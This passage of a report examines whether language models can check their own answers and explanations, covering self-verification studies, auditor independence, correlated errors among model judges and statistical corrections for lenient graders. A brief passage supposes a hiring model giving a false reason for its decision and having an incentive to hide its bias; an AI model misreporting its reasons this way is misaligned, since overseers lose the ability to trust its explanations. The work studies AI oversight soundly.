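This confidence has to beat a measure that doesn't require asking the model a second question. The model has already assigned a probability to every token of its answer, and these probabilities can be combined into a measure of confidence. Phalod tried both the average and the sum of their logarithms, testing five small models on multiple-choice questions about science or common misconceptions. The scores below give the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

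| Model | Science: average | Science: self-check | Science: sum | Misconceptions: average | Misconceptions: self-check | Misconceptions: sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.555 | 0.886 | 0.753 | 0.593 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
| Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.759 | 0.693 | 0.590 | 0.608 | 0.659 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.557 | 0.765 | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.548 | 0.634 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.484 | 0.525 | 0.537 | 0.562 | 0.363 | 0.503 |
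| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.511 | 0.463 | 0.533 | 0.614 | 0.494 | 0.578 |

Qwen2.5-7B's improvement from 0.555 to 0.886 on science questions is less impressive than it looks, because 0.555 is barely better than guessing. The sum reached 0.753 without a second question. If the model answered only the half of the science questions it was most confident about, it would get 12 percent of them wrong with confidence measured by the self-check and 15 percent with confidence measured by the sum.

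On misconceptions, the self-check did better than the average for two models and worse for the other three. The sum did better than the self-check for all five, but that comparison isn't quite fair. The sum and the average can select different answers, and Phalod scored the sum on the answers it selected but the self-check on those the average selected.

TinyLlama's score of 0.363 means it was usually more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones, so high confidence was evidence against an answer. If a model has learned from its training text that people use only a tenth of their brains, it will give that answer and then confirm it, because both responses come from the same error. Phalod suggests a similar explanation, that a model may detect shaky reasoning but not a fluent answer that is false. He adds that the two sets of questions differ in other ways, so the experiment can't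 confirm this.

TinyLlama and the DeepSeek model also got only about 28 percent of the science questions right, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. Models that barely beat guessing have little basis for judging whether an answer is right.

### A new check or an earlier judgment?

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) examined a model's activations in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* and found that the model had largely judged its answer before reaching the instruction to check it.

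The team, mostly from Google DeepMind, mainly studied Google's Gemma 3 27B. The model answered 75.5 percent of about 7,200 trivia questions correctly. When it checked its answers, it accepted 98 percent of the right ones and 68 percent of the wrong ones. An acceptance therefore raises the chance that an answer is right from 75.5 to only 82 percent, while a rejection lowers it to 16 percent. Gemma's rejections are more informative than its acceptances, as with the lenient grader in the earlier example.

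The prompt gave the question and answer, then a line break, then the instruction to verify. Gemma processes text in order, so its activations at the line break can't contain anything about that instruction. Yet a probe using those activations predicted the verdict almost perfectly, scoring 0.986 on the same scale as in Phalod's table.

This earlier judgment reflected more than the confidence with which Gemma had produced the answer. Among its wrong answers, the probability of the answer's tokens was useless for predicting which ones Gemma would accept (0.481), while the confidence it stated in words predicted this much better (0.737). Kumaran and colleagues compare this to the difference between recall and recognition. Someone who can't recall a name may still recognize that a suggested name is wrong. Likewise, the model can assess how well a completed answer fits the question, which is a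 different task from producing it.

The activations at the line break also seem to influence the verdict. When the team blanked out the answer, Gemma could no longer detect errors. Restoring only the activations at the line break recovered about 74 percent of that ability. Removing them from an otherwise intact prompt had no effect, probably because the answer's last token carries much of the same information.

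A self-check can therefore provide information beyond the probability the model assigned to its answer, without any new evidence. But if the verdict mostly reflects a judgment the model has already made, asking for it again probably won't help much, even in a new conversation.

Giving Gemma a chance to revise its answers raised its accuracy from 75.5 to 79.2 percent. When it changed a wrong answer, the new one was right about a third of the time. Its stated confidence barely predicted which changes would succeed (0.524), and its activations were only somewhat better predictors (0.614).

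### Stronger models and longer answers

Larger models can be much better at this. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 models as graders of mathematical proofs, using 200 solutions to recent competition problems from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, which were among the leading models at the time. Human experts spent more than 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps in these solutions. They counted a step as correct only if it was true, had enough support and didn't depend on an earlier mistake.

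| Grader | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps accepted | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 21.3% | 4.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2% | 21.4% | 4.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 56.3% | 1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 85.9% | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.4% | 89.9% | 1.1 |

All five graders accepted most of the correct steps, but the weaker ones also accepted most of the wrong steps. Models that were better at solving hard problems were generally better graders. Pandit and colleagues suggest that a model may need some ability to solve such problems before it can check solutions to them.

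These rates cover solutions by all three models. When each model graded only its own solutions, it usually graded a larger share of the steps correctly than it had solved correctly. Pandit and colleagues conclude that checking tends to be easier than solving. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model could match its solving accuracy by approving every step.

Gemini caught a smaller share of the errors in its own solutions than in the other models' solutions. This may be because Gemini's errors were harder to spot, not because they were its own, since GPT-5 also caught the smallest share in Gemini's solutions.

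Longer reasoning improved grading more than repeated checks did. Pandit and colleagues scored graders from 0 to 100 by combining the share of correct steps accepted with the share of wrong steps rejected. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B scored 60 when it reasoned briefly and 71 when it reasoned at length. Taking a majority vote of up to 16 brief checks made almost no difference, which would be expected if the checks mostly made the same mistakes.

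Training can also improve self-verification. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained copies of three Qwen2.5 models on math problems. They rewarded one copy of each model for solving problems, and another only for correctly judging whether its own solutions were right. Half of the solutions in each batch were wrong, so a model that approved everything would have been right only half the time.

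After being trained to check solutions, the smallest model correctly judged 62.3 percent of another model's solutions, up from 45.6 percent. A copy trained to solve problems reached only 46.0 percent. Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve problems doesn't teach a model to check solutions. But this difference almost disappeared in the largest model, where the copy trained to check scored 69.5 percent and the copy trained to solve scored 68.8 percent.

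Learning to check did help the models solve problems. The copy of the largest model trained to check solved 38.4 percent of the problems, compared with 38.9 percent for the copy trained to solve them, and it used about a quarter as much text. However, this training requires an answer key, because a program has to determine whether each solution is right before it can reward the model's verdict.

### From answers to explanations

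A model is most likely to catch errors in its own answer when it can check the answer in a way that is simpler than solving the original problem and could show the answer to be wrong. It also helps if the model can solve similar problems, and if its errors are slips rather than the result of false information that it will use again when checking. The evidence for this last condition is the weakest because it comes mainly from Phalod's comparison of two quite different sets of questions.

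None of these studies tested whether models can check explanations of their own behavior or of a network's features, but feature labels seem well suited to a test like MirageCheck. Suppose GPT-3.5-turbo labels feature 476 "legal language" and, in a new conversation, labels it "set phrases in contracts". The feature should fire on a trial report if the first label is right, but not if the second is. Researchers could test this by giving the network a trial report and recording whether the feature fires, which would be more reliable than asking a model what it sees in a scan.

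The same approach can work for a model's explanation of its own behavior if a rival explanation predicts something different. The hiring model discussed earlier gave a lack of experience as its reason, and deleting "women's" from the résumé would test that explanation.

A rival explanation can be tested only if someone thinks of it. In MirageCheck, the same model proposes the rival, and the medical models repeated their original error in about four out of five new attempts. If the hiring model keeps citing lack of experience, or has an incentive to hide its bias, it might not occur to anyone to test the word "women's".

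Other explanations predict nothing definite. If a model says that it "weighed all the relevant factors", there may be no result that would show it was wrong, so the grader can only give an opinion. The closest comparison in these studies is with proofs, where a grader has to decide whether each step has enough support. ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, a relatively strong open model, accepted a step that made a general claim after proving it for only one value, and it accepted a proof by cases that left out a case. An explanation that gives a real reason but omits the decisive one has a similar gap, which may be harder to notice because there is no list of cases an explanation has to cover.

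## What makes an auditor independent, and does another model qualify?

If a model often approves its own mistakes, the obvious remedy is to have someone else check its work. Accountants have detailed rules about who counts as independent, but these deal mostly with money and relationships. Two unconnected graders can still make the same mistakes, a problem that the rules don't cover and that matters at least as much with language models.

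### What accountants mean by independence

The international code of ethics for accountants, issued by the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA), divides independence into two parts. Independence of mind means reaching a conclusion without influences that compromise professional judgment. Independence in appearance means avoiding circumstances that would probably lead a reasonable and informed outsider to think the auditor's judgment was compromised. An honest auditor who owns shares in a client might have independence of mind but not independence in appearance. Outsiders can check only independence in appearance, because nobody can inspect an auditor's state of mind.

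The code lists five threats:

- Self-interest. A financial or other interest influences the accountant's judgment.
- Self-review. The accountant relies on earlier work without evaluating it properly, because the accountant or someone else at the same firm did that work.
- Advocacy. The accountant promotes a client's position so strongly that objectivity suffers.
- Familiarity. A long or close relationship makes the accountant too sympathetic to the client or too accepting of its work.
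- Intimidation. Real or perceived pressure keeps the accountant from acting objectively.

Self-grading is a nearly perfect example of the self-review threat. The code extends that threat to work by colleagues, so using a second model from the same developer wouldn't remove it, let alone starting a new conversation with the same model.

A threat isn't proof of bias. Accountants must ask whether a reasonable and informed outsider would find the threat acceptable. If not, they must remove its cause, reduce it with safeguards or turn down the work. The code also warns about unconscious bias, including automation bias, a tendency to favor the output of automated systems even when there is reason to doubt it. People who accept a model's grade too readily have the same problem.

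The U.S. *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* made some of these ideas law for public companies. A firm that audits a company can't also keep its books, design its financial information systems, value its assets or run its internal audit, because the firm could end up checking its own work. A firm also can't audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief took part in that company's audit as the firm's employee within the previous year. The partner who leads an audit and the partner who reviews it must each hand over to someone else after five years in a row.

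Under the act, companies still hire and pay their auditors, although a committee of the company's board has to approve the work. The U.S. Congress ordered a study of whether companies should have to change audit firms regularly, but did not require them to do so. More than a decade later, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that they knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of outside auditors, and they tested such a reform in India.

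### An experiment with pollution auditors

In 1996, the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid an auditor, who measured its emissions and reported them to the state regulator. The regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports, and an audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000. Duflo and colleagues concluded that auditors often didn't take all the required measurements.

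The experiment lasted two years and covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The team calls these visits back-checks.
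4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. It ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

The other plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors. Late in the second year, the colleges visited a sample of these plants too, which let the team compare reports with independent measurements under both systems. The figures below combine the team's estimates for all pollutants:

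| Readings within the legal limit | Plant chose the auditor | Researchers assigned the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| According to back-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| According to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |

The gap between auditors and back-checks shrank from 28.8 to 5.4 percentage points. Under the old system, auditors also tended to report values just below the limit. For boiler dust, 73 percent of their readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19 percent of the back-checks. The auditors reported that only 7 percent of the plants were over the limit, compared with 59 percent in the back-checks.

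The table allows a rough estimate of how informative an auditor's approval was. If auditors never reported a violation when a reading was within the limit, then under the old system they passed about 65 percent of the readings that should have failed. A pass was therefore about 1.5 times as likely for a reading within the limit as for one over it. Under the new system, auditors passed about 14 percent of the readings that should have failed, and this likelihood ratio was about 7.

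Some firms worked under both systems at the same time. Their reports for plants assigned to them under the new system were 18 percentage points less likely to show a reading within the limit than their reports under the old one, so the new system didn't succeed just by attracting more honest firms.

The plants with assigned auditors also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the result. Capping the highest readings reduces the difference to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though the team considers those readings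 genuine.

The experiment can't show which of the four parts mattered most, because every plant under the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy-based pay began, which suggests the pay had its own effect, but the team had no randomized comparison for it. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in business. Without back-checks, a plant could secretly pay its assigned auditor for a good report.

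Auditors can also be biased without meaning to be. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Max Bazerman and others from 1997 and 2002, which suggests that auditors psychologically cannot stay impartial when they are deeply involved in their clients' interests. In Gujarat, changing the incentives removed most of the false reporting, so the auditors could probably control most of it. But even under the new system, 39 percent of the auditors' dust readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14 percent of the back-checks. The experiment doesn't show whether dishonesty, habit or unconscious bias caused the remaining difference.

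### Independence of interest and independence of error

The reform in Gujarat gave auditors independence of interest, which means that neither a grader nor whoever controls it gains from a favorable grade. A grader has a separate kind of independence, independence of error, if the things that misled the explainer are no more likely to mislead the grader. Two graders have independence of error if, among explanations of equal quality, a mistake by one doesn't make the same mistake by the other more likely.

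A grader can have no stake in a result without having independent sources of error, and vice versa. The engineering colleges had no stake in the results, but they used the same technology and procedures as the auditors. If the standard method had underestimated a pollutant, both sets of readings would have been too low, and comparing them would not have revealed the error. Conversely, an OpenAI researcher who records when feature 476 fires may want OpenAI's methods to look good, but the recording doesn't depend on whether GPT-3.5-turbo associates "pursuant" with law in general.

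A rival company may have no interest in the result, but its model may still make the same errors as the model it grades. Suppose OpenAI asks Anthropic's Claude to grade GPT-3.5-turbo's label "legal language". Anthropic gains nothing if the label passes. But Claude has also been trained on much public text in which "pursuant" appears in legal documents, so it may accept the label just as readily. The grading also wouldn't be fully independent of OpenAI's interests, because OpenAI would still choose the grader and the prompt and decide whether to publish the result.

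### How often do models share mistakes?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. On one public leaderboard, 71 models had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they agreed 60 percent of the time on average, compared with the 33 percent expected if they chose among the wrong options at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, they agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent expected from random choice.

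Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs, which makes it harder to find two highly accurate graders with independent errors. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

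However, random choice is a low baseline. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so people would probably also pick the same one more than a third of the time. If the answer key is wrong, good models that agree on the right answer will be counted as sharing an error. That might explain part of the link between accuracy and shared errors.

Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the key for grading the others. A judge of this kind approves any wrong answer that it shares, and rejects any right answer to a question it got wrong itself. Its overall error is therefore

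judged accuracy − true accuracy = share of questions with the same wrong answer − share of questions that only the judge gets wrong

Suppose that, out of 100 questions, the judge gets 20 wrong and the other model gets 40 wrong, including 15 that both get wrong. If they give the same answer to 60 percent of those 15, the judge approves 9 wrong answers. It also rejects 5 right answers, so the other model scores 64 instead of 60. If they agreed on only a third of the 15, the two kinds of mistake would cancel out, leaving the score at 60. In the study, judges generally overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

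The judges in that experiment only compared answers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models read answers by 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions and decide, without an answer key, whether each was right. The 39 models also answered multiple-choice versions of the questions, which the team used to measure their accuracy and their similarity to each judge:

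similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the average chance that two models choose the same option, based on the probabilities they give to each one. Expected agreement is what two models with the same accuracies would reach if their errors were unrelated. For two models that each answer 80 percent of four-option questions correctly, expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 3, or about 0.65. If they actually agree 80 percent of the time, their similarity is about 0.42.

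All nine judges tended to give higher scores to models that were more similar to them. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71 percent of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama had answered more of the multiple-choice versions correctly (51 percent compared with 41 percent). The pattern also held for models from different families.

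Similarity and accuracy overlap, because good models tend to resemble good judges. Goel and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.84 between a model's similarity to the judge and its score. After they adjusted for the accuracy of the models being graded, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. They call the remaining effect affinity bias, after interviewers' tendency to prefer candidates like themselves. The name suggests favoritism, but a judge that approved whatever it believed would produce the same pattern. Goel's team, like Kim and colleagues, also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

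### Nine judges and about two votes

Evaluators often use a panel of models to try to cancel out the errors of individual models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, a preprint from Apple, Kohli (2026) tested how well this works with nine models from seven families. In the main test, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the one most of 100 human annotators chose.

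The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones by the formula for effective votes. Kohli repeated the test on another collection of sentence pairs, a task with two competing hypotheses, and a task of choosing the better of two replies.

| | Sentence pairs (MNLI) | Sentence pairs (SNLI) | Two hypotheses (AlphaNLI) | Better reply (RewardBench) |
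|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Accuracy of the majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Expected accuracy with independent errors | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

The panel was never clearly better than its best member, and on three of the four tasks it was worse. But nobody knows which judge is best without an answer key, so a panel still offers some protection against relying on a bad one. The more sophisticated ways of weighting votes that worked reliably closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy expected if the judges' errors were independent.

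Unanimous agreement was also weaker evidence than it seemed. When all nine judges agreed on an answer in the main test, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent if their errors had been independent.

Choosing judges from different companies made little difference. In the main test, the average error correlation was about 0.44 for judges from the same company and 0.39 for judges from different companies. The three most strongly correlated pairs each combined models from different companies: Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude, and Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the number of effective votes fell to 1.93. Asking all nine judges to reason step by step lowered the number to 1.94.

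Kohli estimates that panels of people would count as 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the first three tasks, about twice as many as the models. This comparison favors people, because the majority view of human annotators defined the right answers. A mistake shared by most people would count as correct, and a model that avoided it would lose credit. The main test also deliberately included many sentence pairs on which people disagreed. But ambiguity can't explain the whole result, because the nine judges counted as only 2.67 votes even on pairs where at least 80 percent of people agreed.

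### When a second model is worth asking

None of these studies had models grade explanations. Their tasks had short, fixed answers or clear right and wrong answers, so errors might overlap more or less when models grade feature labels. The results still show that coming from different companies is poor evidence that two models make independent errors. The overlap has to be measured, as in the swapped-grader test for jointly trained pairs.

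Suppose researchers collect 100 labels that recorded activations have shown to be wrong. GPT-3.5-turbo approves 70 of them and a rival model approves 60. If their mistakes were independent, both would approve the same 42 or so labels. If that overlap is 58 instead, the rival approves 83 percent of the 70 bad labels that GPT-3.5-turbo approved.

Suppose the rival approves 90 percent of good labels, whether or not GPT-3.5-turbo approves them. On its own, a pass from the rival has a likelihood ratio of 90 ÷ 60, or 1.5. After a pass from GPT-3.5-turbo, the ratio is 90 ÷ 83, or about 1.1. Although the rival is slightly stricter than GPT-3.5-turbo and did not write the label, its approval adds almost no evidence that the label is good once GPT-3.5-turbo has approved it.

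A different kind of evidence can help more than another opinion. *9 Judges, 2 Votes*, elmerdata's blog post about Kohli's study, describes an August 2026 paper by Yang Shu that added an outside check, such as running a set of software tests, to a panel's judgments. According to the post, the number of effective votes barely changed, but accuracy rose by 10 to 23 percentage points on cases where the panel was split and did not rise on the rest.

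We would expect this if the check counted as one extra vote, since one vote can change the outcome only when the others are almost evenly divided. The check would then have no effect on a unanimous mistake, when the panel most needs correcting. If the activations show that feature 476 does not activate on trial reports, nine approvals of the explanation "legal language" shouldn't override that evidence.

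### When developers grade their own systems

A developer that grades its own system with its own model may lack both kinds of independence. For example, in its work on natural language autoencoders, Anthropic used Claude models to supply the activations, explain them and check the explanations. Anthropic had also developed the method, so it had an interest in its success.

In the accountants' terms, this involves both self-interest and self-review. But Anthropic's team also published unflattering results, including the finding that the explanations made many false claims. The model that checked those claims compared them with the passage rather than judging the explanation alone, and a person could repeat the comparison. Outsiders such as Dingeto could also run their own tests on a publicly released pair.

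Publishing enough for others to check the work is a good safeguard against self-review. It works less well for claims about what a model was "thinking", because a passage can't confirm them. It also doesn't provide independence in appearance, because when a company reports an unflattering result, readers can't tell whether it would also have published one that threatened a product.

Internal evaluation still has advantages. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), part of a U.S. government agency's report on holding AI developers accountable, notes that developers have better access to relevant material and that internal evaluations were more mature than independent ones at the time. Internal evaluations can also lead to changes while a system is still in development. Some companies and trade groups that advised the agency added that developers might examine themselves less thoroughly if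 they had to publish their self-assessments.

Access to the model matters especially for explanations of a network's features. Researchers need the model's activations to record when a feature fires, and developers of closed models usually don't share them. An outside auditor who receives only the label and some sample passages may be impartial but can only give an opinion on whether the label fits. The developer's own staff could use the label to predict when the feature fires and check those predictions against the activations, so their grade might be more informative even though they are less independent.

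NTIA concludes that self-assessment is unlikely to be sufficient, because developers may be more forgiving of themselves than outsiders would be and because people in other fields have found independent evaluation necessary. It treats self-assessment as a starting point for an outside audit, and it wants auditors to disclose what they examined and how, especially while there are no common standards.

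The advantages of access are also a reason to give it to outsiders. In Gujarat, both the auditors and the college staff could enter the plants and take samples. A developer could similarly let an outside auditor choose the test passages, record the activations and publish the scores, without handing over the model's weights. The auditor would have the developer's access without sharing its interests. However, this would take up the developer's time and might expose trade secrets, and the auditor would need expertise that few people outside the large developers have.

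The Gujarat experiment suggests that such an auditor shouldn't depend on the developer for future work. If developers choose among competing auditors and pay them directly, a lenient auditor can expect to win more contracts. Random assignment and payment from a shared fund would weaken that incentive. Repeating a random sample of the auditor's measurements would also be fairly easy, because it requires only new passages and another run of the model.

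### What rules ask of developers

Banks have faced a similar problem with the statistical models they use to estimate risk. According to elmerdata, U.S. regulators advised in 2011 that the people who validate a model should generally not develop or use it, and should have no stake in whether it passes. Validators also need the competence to find the model's limitations and enough influence to get them addressed. A grader needs that influence too, because its rejection is of little use if the developer can ignore it.

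The European Union's AI Act relies heavily on developers to check themselves. As elmerdata reads it, developers of most kinds of high-risk systems will be able to assess their own compliance without an outside body. For the general-purpose models that pose the greatest risks, the act requires developers to carry out evaluation and adversarial testing. Under a voluntary code of practice that accompanies the act, they should also bring in independent external evaluators, unless they can't find a qualified one.

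These rules mostly concern who does the evaluating and whose interests they serve. As elmerdata points out, an evaluator can be organizationally independent and still make the same errors as the system it evaluates. An outside firm with no ties to a developer could meet an independence requirement and still grade the explanations with the developer's own model, or with a rival's model that shares most of the same mistakes. To rule this out, an auditor would have to report how often its grader approves explanations already known to be wrong, and how many of those the developer's own grader also approves.

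## How can self-given grades be corrected with a few outside judgements?

A developer with 10,000 explanations may only be able to have people check 200 of them. If the grader's mistakes on those 200 are typical, they show how far off its grades are for the whole collection. The developer can then estimate what share of the explanations is good, but can't tell which ones are.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

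Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, which miss some cases of a disease and wrongly report others. It uses two rates:

- Sensitivity is the share of good explanations that the grader passes.
- Specificity is the share of bad explanations that the grader fails. The false acceptance rate is 1 minus the specificity.

The grader's passes include some good explanations and some bad ones. If the true rate is the share of explanations that are good, then

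observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a model passes 80 percent of its own 10,000 explanations. Outsiders grade a random 200 of them and find 100 good and 100 bad. The model passed 90 of the good ones and failed 30 of the bad ones, so its sensitivity is 0.90 and its specificity is 0.30. The corrected rate is (0.80 + 0.30 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.30 − 1), which is 0.10 ÷ 0.20, or 50 percent. This is consistent with the 80 percent pass rate, because a model with these error rates would pass 4,500 of 5,000 good explanations and 3,500 of 5,000 bad ones, or 8,000 in all.

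Of the 8,000 explanations the model passed, 4,500 (56 percent) are good, so a pass is still weak evidence that any single explanation is good.

### How far off the corrected rate can be

The denominator is the difference between the grader's pass rates for good and bad explanations, here 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20. Dividing by 0.20 multiplies any error in the observed rate by five. With 10,000 explanations, the 95 percent margin of error is about 0.8 percentage points for the observed rate and about 4 points for the corrected rate.

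Errors in the other two rates affect the corrected rate more. The specificity is estimated from only 100 bad explanations, so its margin of error is about 9 points. The corrected rate would be 9 percent if the true specificity were 0.21, and 66 percent if it were 0.39.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, combine all three sources of error in one formula. Write *p* for the observed rate among *n* explanations and *t* for the corrected rate. Write *s* for the sensitivity, estimated from *g* good explanations, and *c* for the specificity, estimated from *b* bad ones. Then

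variance = (p(1 − p) ÷ n + t² × s(1 − s) ÷ g + (1 − t)² × c(1 − c) ÷ b) ÷ (s + c − 1)²

In the example, applying this correction to the model's 10,000 grades gives 50 percent, plus or minus 27 points. Ignoring those grades gives a much more precise answer, because the outsiders found that half of a random sample was good, and that alone gives 50 percent, plus or minus 7 points.

Lee and colleagues also worked out when the correction does better than outside grades alone. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85 percent even in the most favorable case, where half the items are good. None of the seven model judges they tested was accurate enough on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

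The correction fails as its denominator approaches zero, which happens when the grader passes good and bad explanations almost equally often. Too few outside grades can also produce impossible results. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one specificity estimate was based on only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge model found no defects in a batch of an AI agent's work in which people confirmed 23. The formula can't recover defects that the judge never reports, and it put the defect rate at zero or below.

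The correction is much safer when the judge is accurate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied it to a model that decided whether pairs of comments from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. The model correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs (its sensitivity) and 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs (its specificity), so the correction multiplied errors in the observed rate by only 1.2.

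### Prediction-powered inference

A more general method, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't need sensitivity or specificity. It measures how much the self-grades differ from the outside grades on average in the sample, and subtracts that difference:

estimate = average self-grade in the collection − average of (self-grade − outside grade) in the sample

In the example, the model passed 160 of the 200 explanations in the sample and the outsiders passed 100, so the self-grades are 30 points too high. Subtracting 30 points from 80 percent gives a corrected pass rate of 50 percent. The method only compares averages, so it also works for scores such as 7 out of 10. If the sample is random, even a useless grader doesn't bias the estimate, but the estimate is less precise.

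A refinement called PPI++ limits that loss by giving the self-grades a weight, λ:

estimate = average outside grade in the sample + λ × (average self-grade in the collection − average self-grade in the sample)

Researchers choose λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the self-grades carry no information, λ is close to zero and the outside grades decide the result. The table compares the methods when half the explanations are good and outsiders have graded 200:

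| 95% margin in percentage points (invented graders) | Lenient grader: sensitivity 0.90, specificity 0.30 | Accurate grader: both 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside grades alone | ±6.9 | ±6.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±27.1 | ±5.3 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±7.8 | ±4.5 |
| PPI++ | ±6.7 | ±4.2 |

With the lenient grader, PPI++ is about as precise as 213 outside grades alone, so the model's 10,000 grades add as much precision as about 13 more outside grades. The accurate grader's 10,000 grades add as much as about 337 more. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples.

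However, the Rogan–Gladen correction has an advantage when researchers reuse old outside grades. Suppose the same lenient grader passes 74 percent of the explanations in a new collection where only 20 percent are good. If its error rates haven't changed, Rogan–Gladen gives the right answer, 0.04 ÷ 0.20, or 20 percent. Prediction-powered inference subtracts the old difference of 30 points and gives 44 percent. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen for this reason, but its margin here is about 37 points, so being right on average isn't much help.

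Both methods have worked reasonably well on real model judges. Lee and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini judge replies from six models in Chatbot Arena, then corrected its verdicts using human votes on a tenth of the comparisons. The correction reduced the bias for every model, and the 95 percent intervals contained the true win rate 95 to 99 percent of the time. But the intervals averaged 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) used prediction-powered inference to rank models on three benchmarks. With labels for only 5 percent of the items, its intervals contained the true value 89 to 95 percent of the time.

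According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most of this work assumes that researchers choose which items to have checked without regard to earlier results. If outsiders mainly check explanations that look suspicious, they will find more errors than in a random sample, and the simple formulas above will overcorrect.

### Planted errors

When most explanations are good, outsiders may have to grade many to find 100 bad ones. Researchers can instead make bad explanations by altering ones they know to be right, then count how many of the altered ones the grader passes. If it passes 70 of 100, its estimated specificity is 0.30.

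*EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, inserted one defect into each of 120 sound answers. Half the defects changed one digit, and half misstated a rule or formula. The judge checked each altered step and, separately, the original. A defect counted as caught only if the judge flagged the altered step and not the original, so a judge that flagged everything would score zero. *MAWILE* (2026), a tool for testing judges, also makes wording changes that shouldn't affect the grade.

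Someone also has to check the planted errors, because an edit meant to add an error can leave the explanation true. To check its medical errors, *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) used a model, automated tests and a review by clinicians. Unaltered items can also contain mistakes. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) points out that a judge that flags an answer without a planted error may have found a real one.

The bigger problem is that the result applies only to errors like the planted ones. A label taken from another feature, as in the shuffled-explanation control, is an error that almost any grader would notice. Suppose the lenient grader passes only 20 percent of such labels but 70 percent of the bad explanations it actually writes. The planted errors then give a specificity of 0.80, and the corrected rate is 0.60 ÷ 0.70, or 86 percent. The true rate is 50 percent, so the corrected rate is further off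 than the uncorrected 80 percent.

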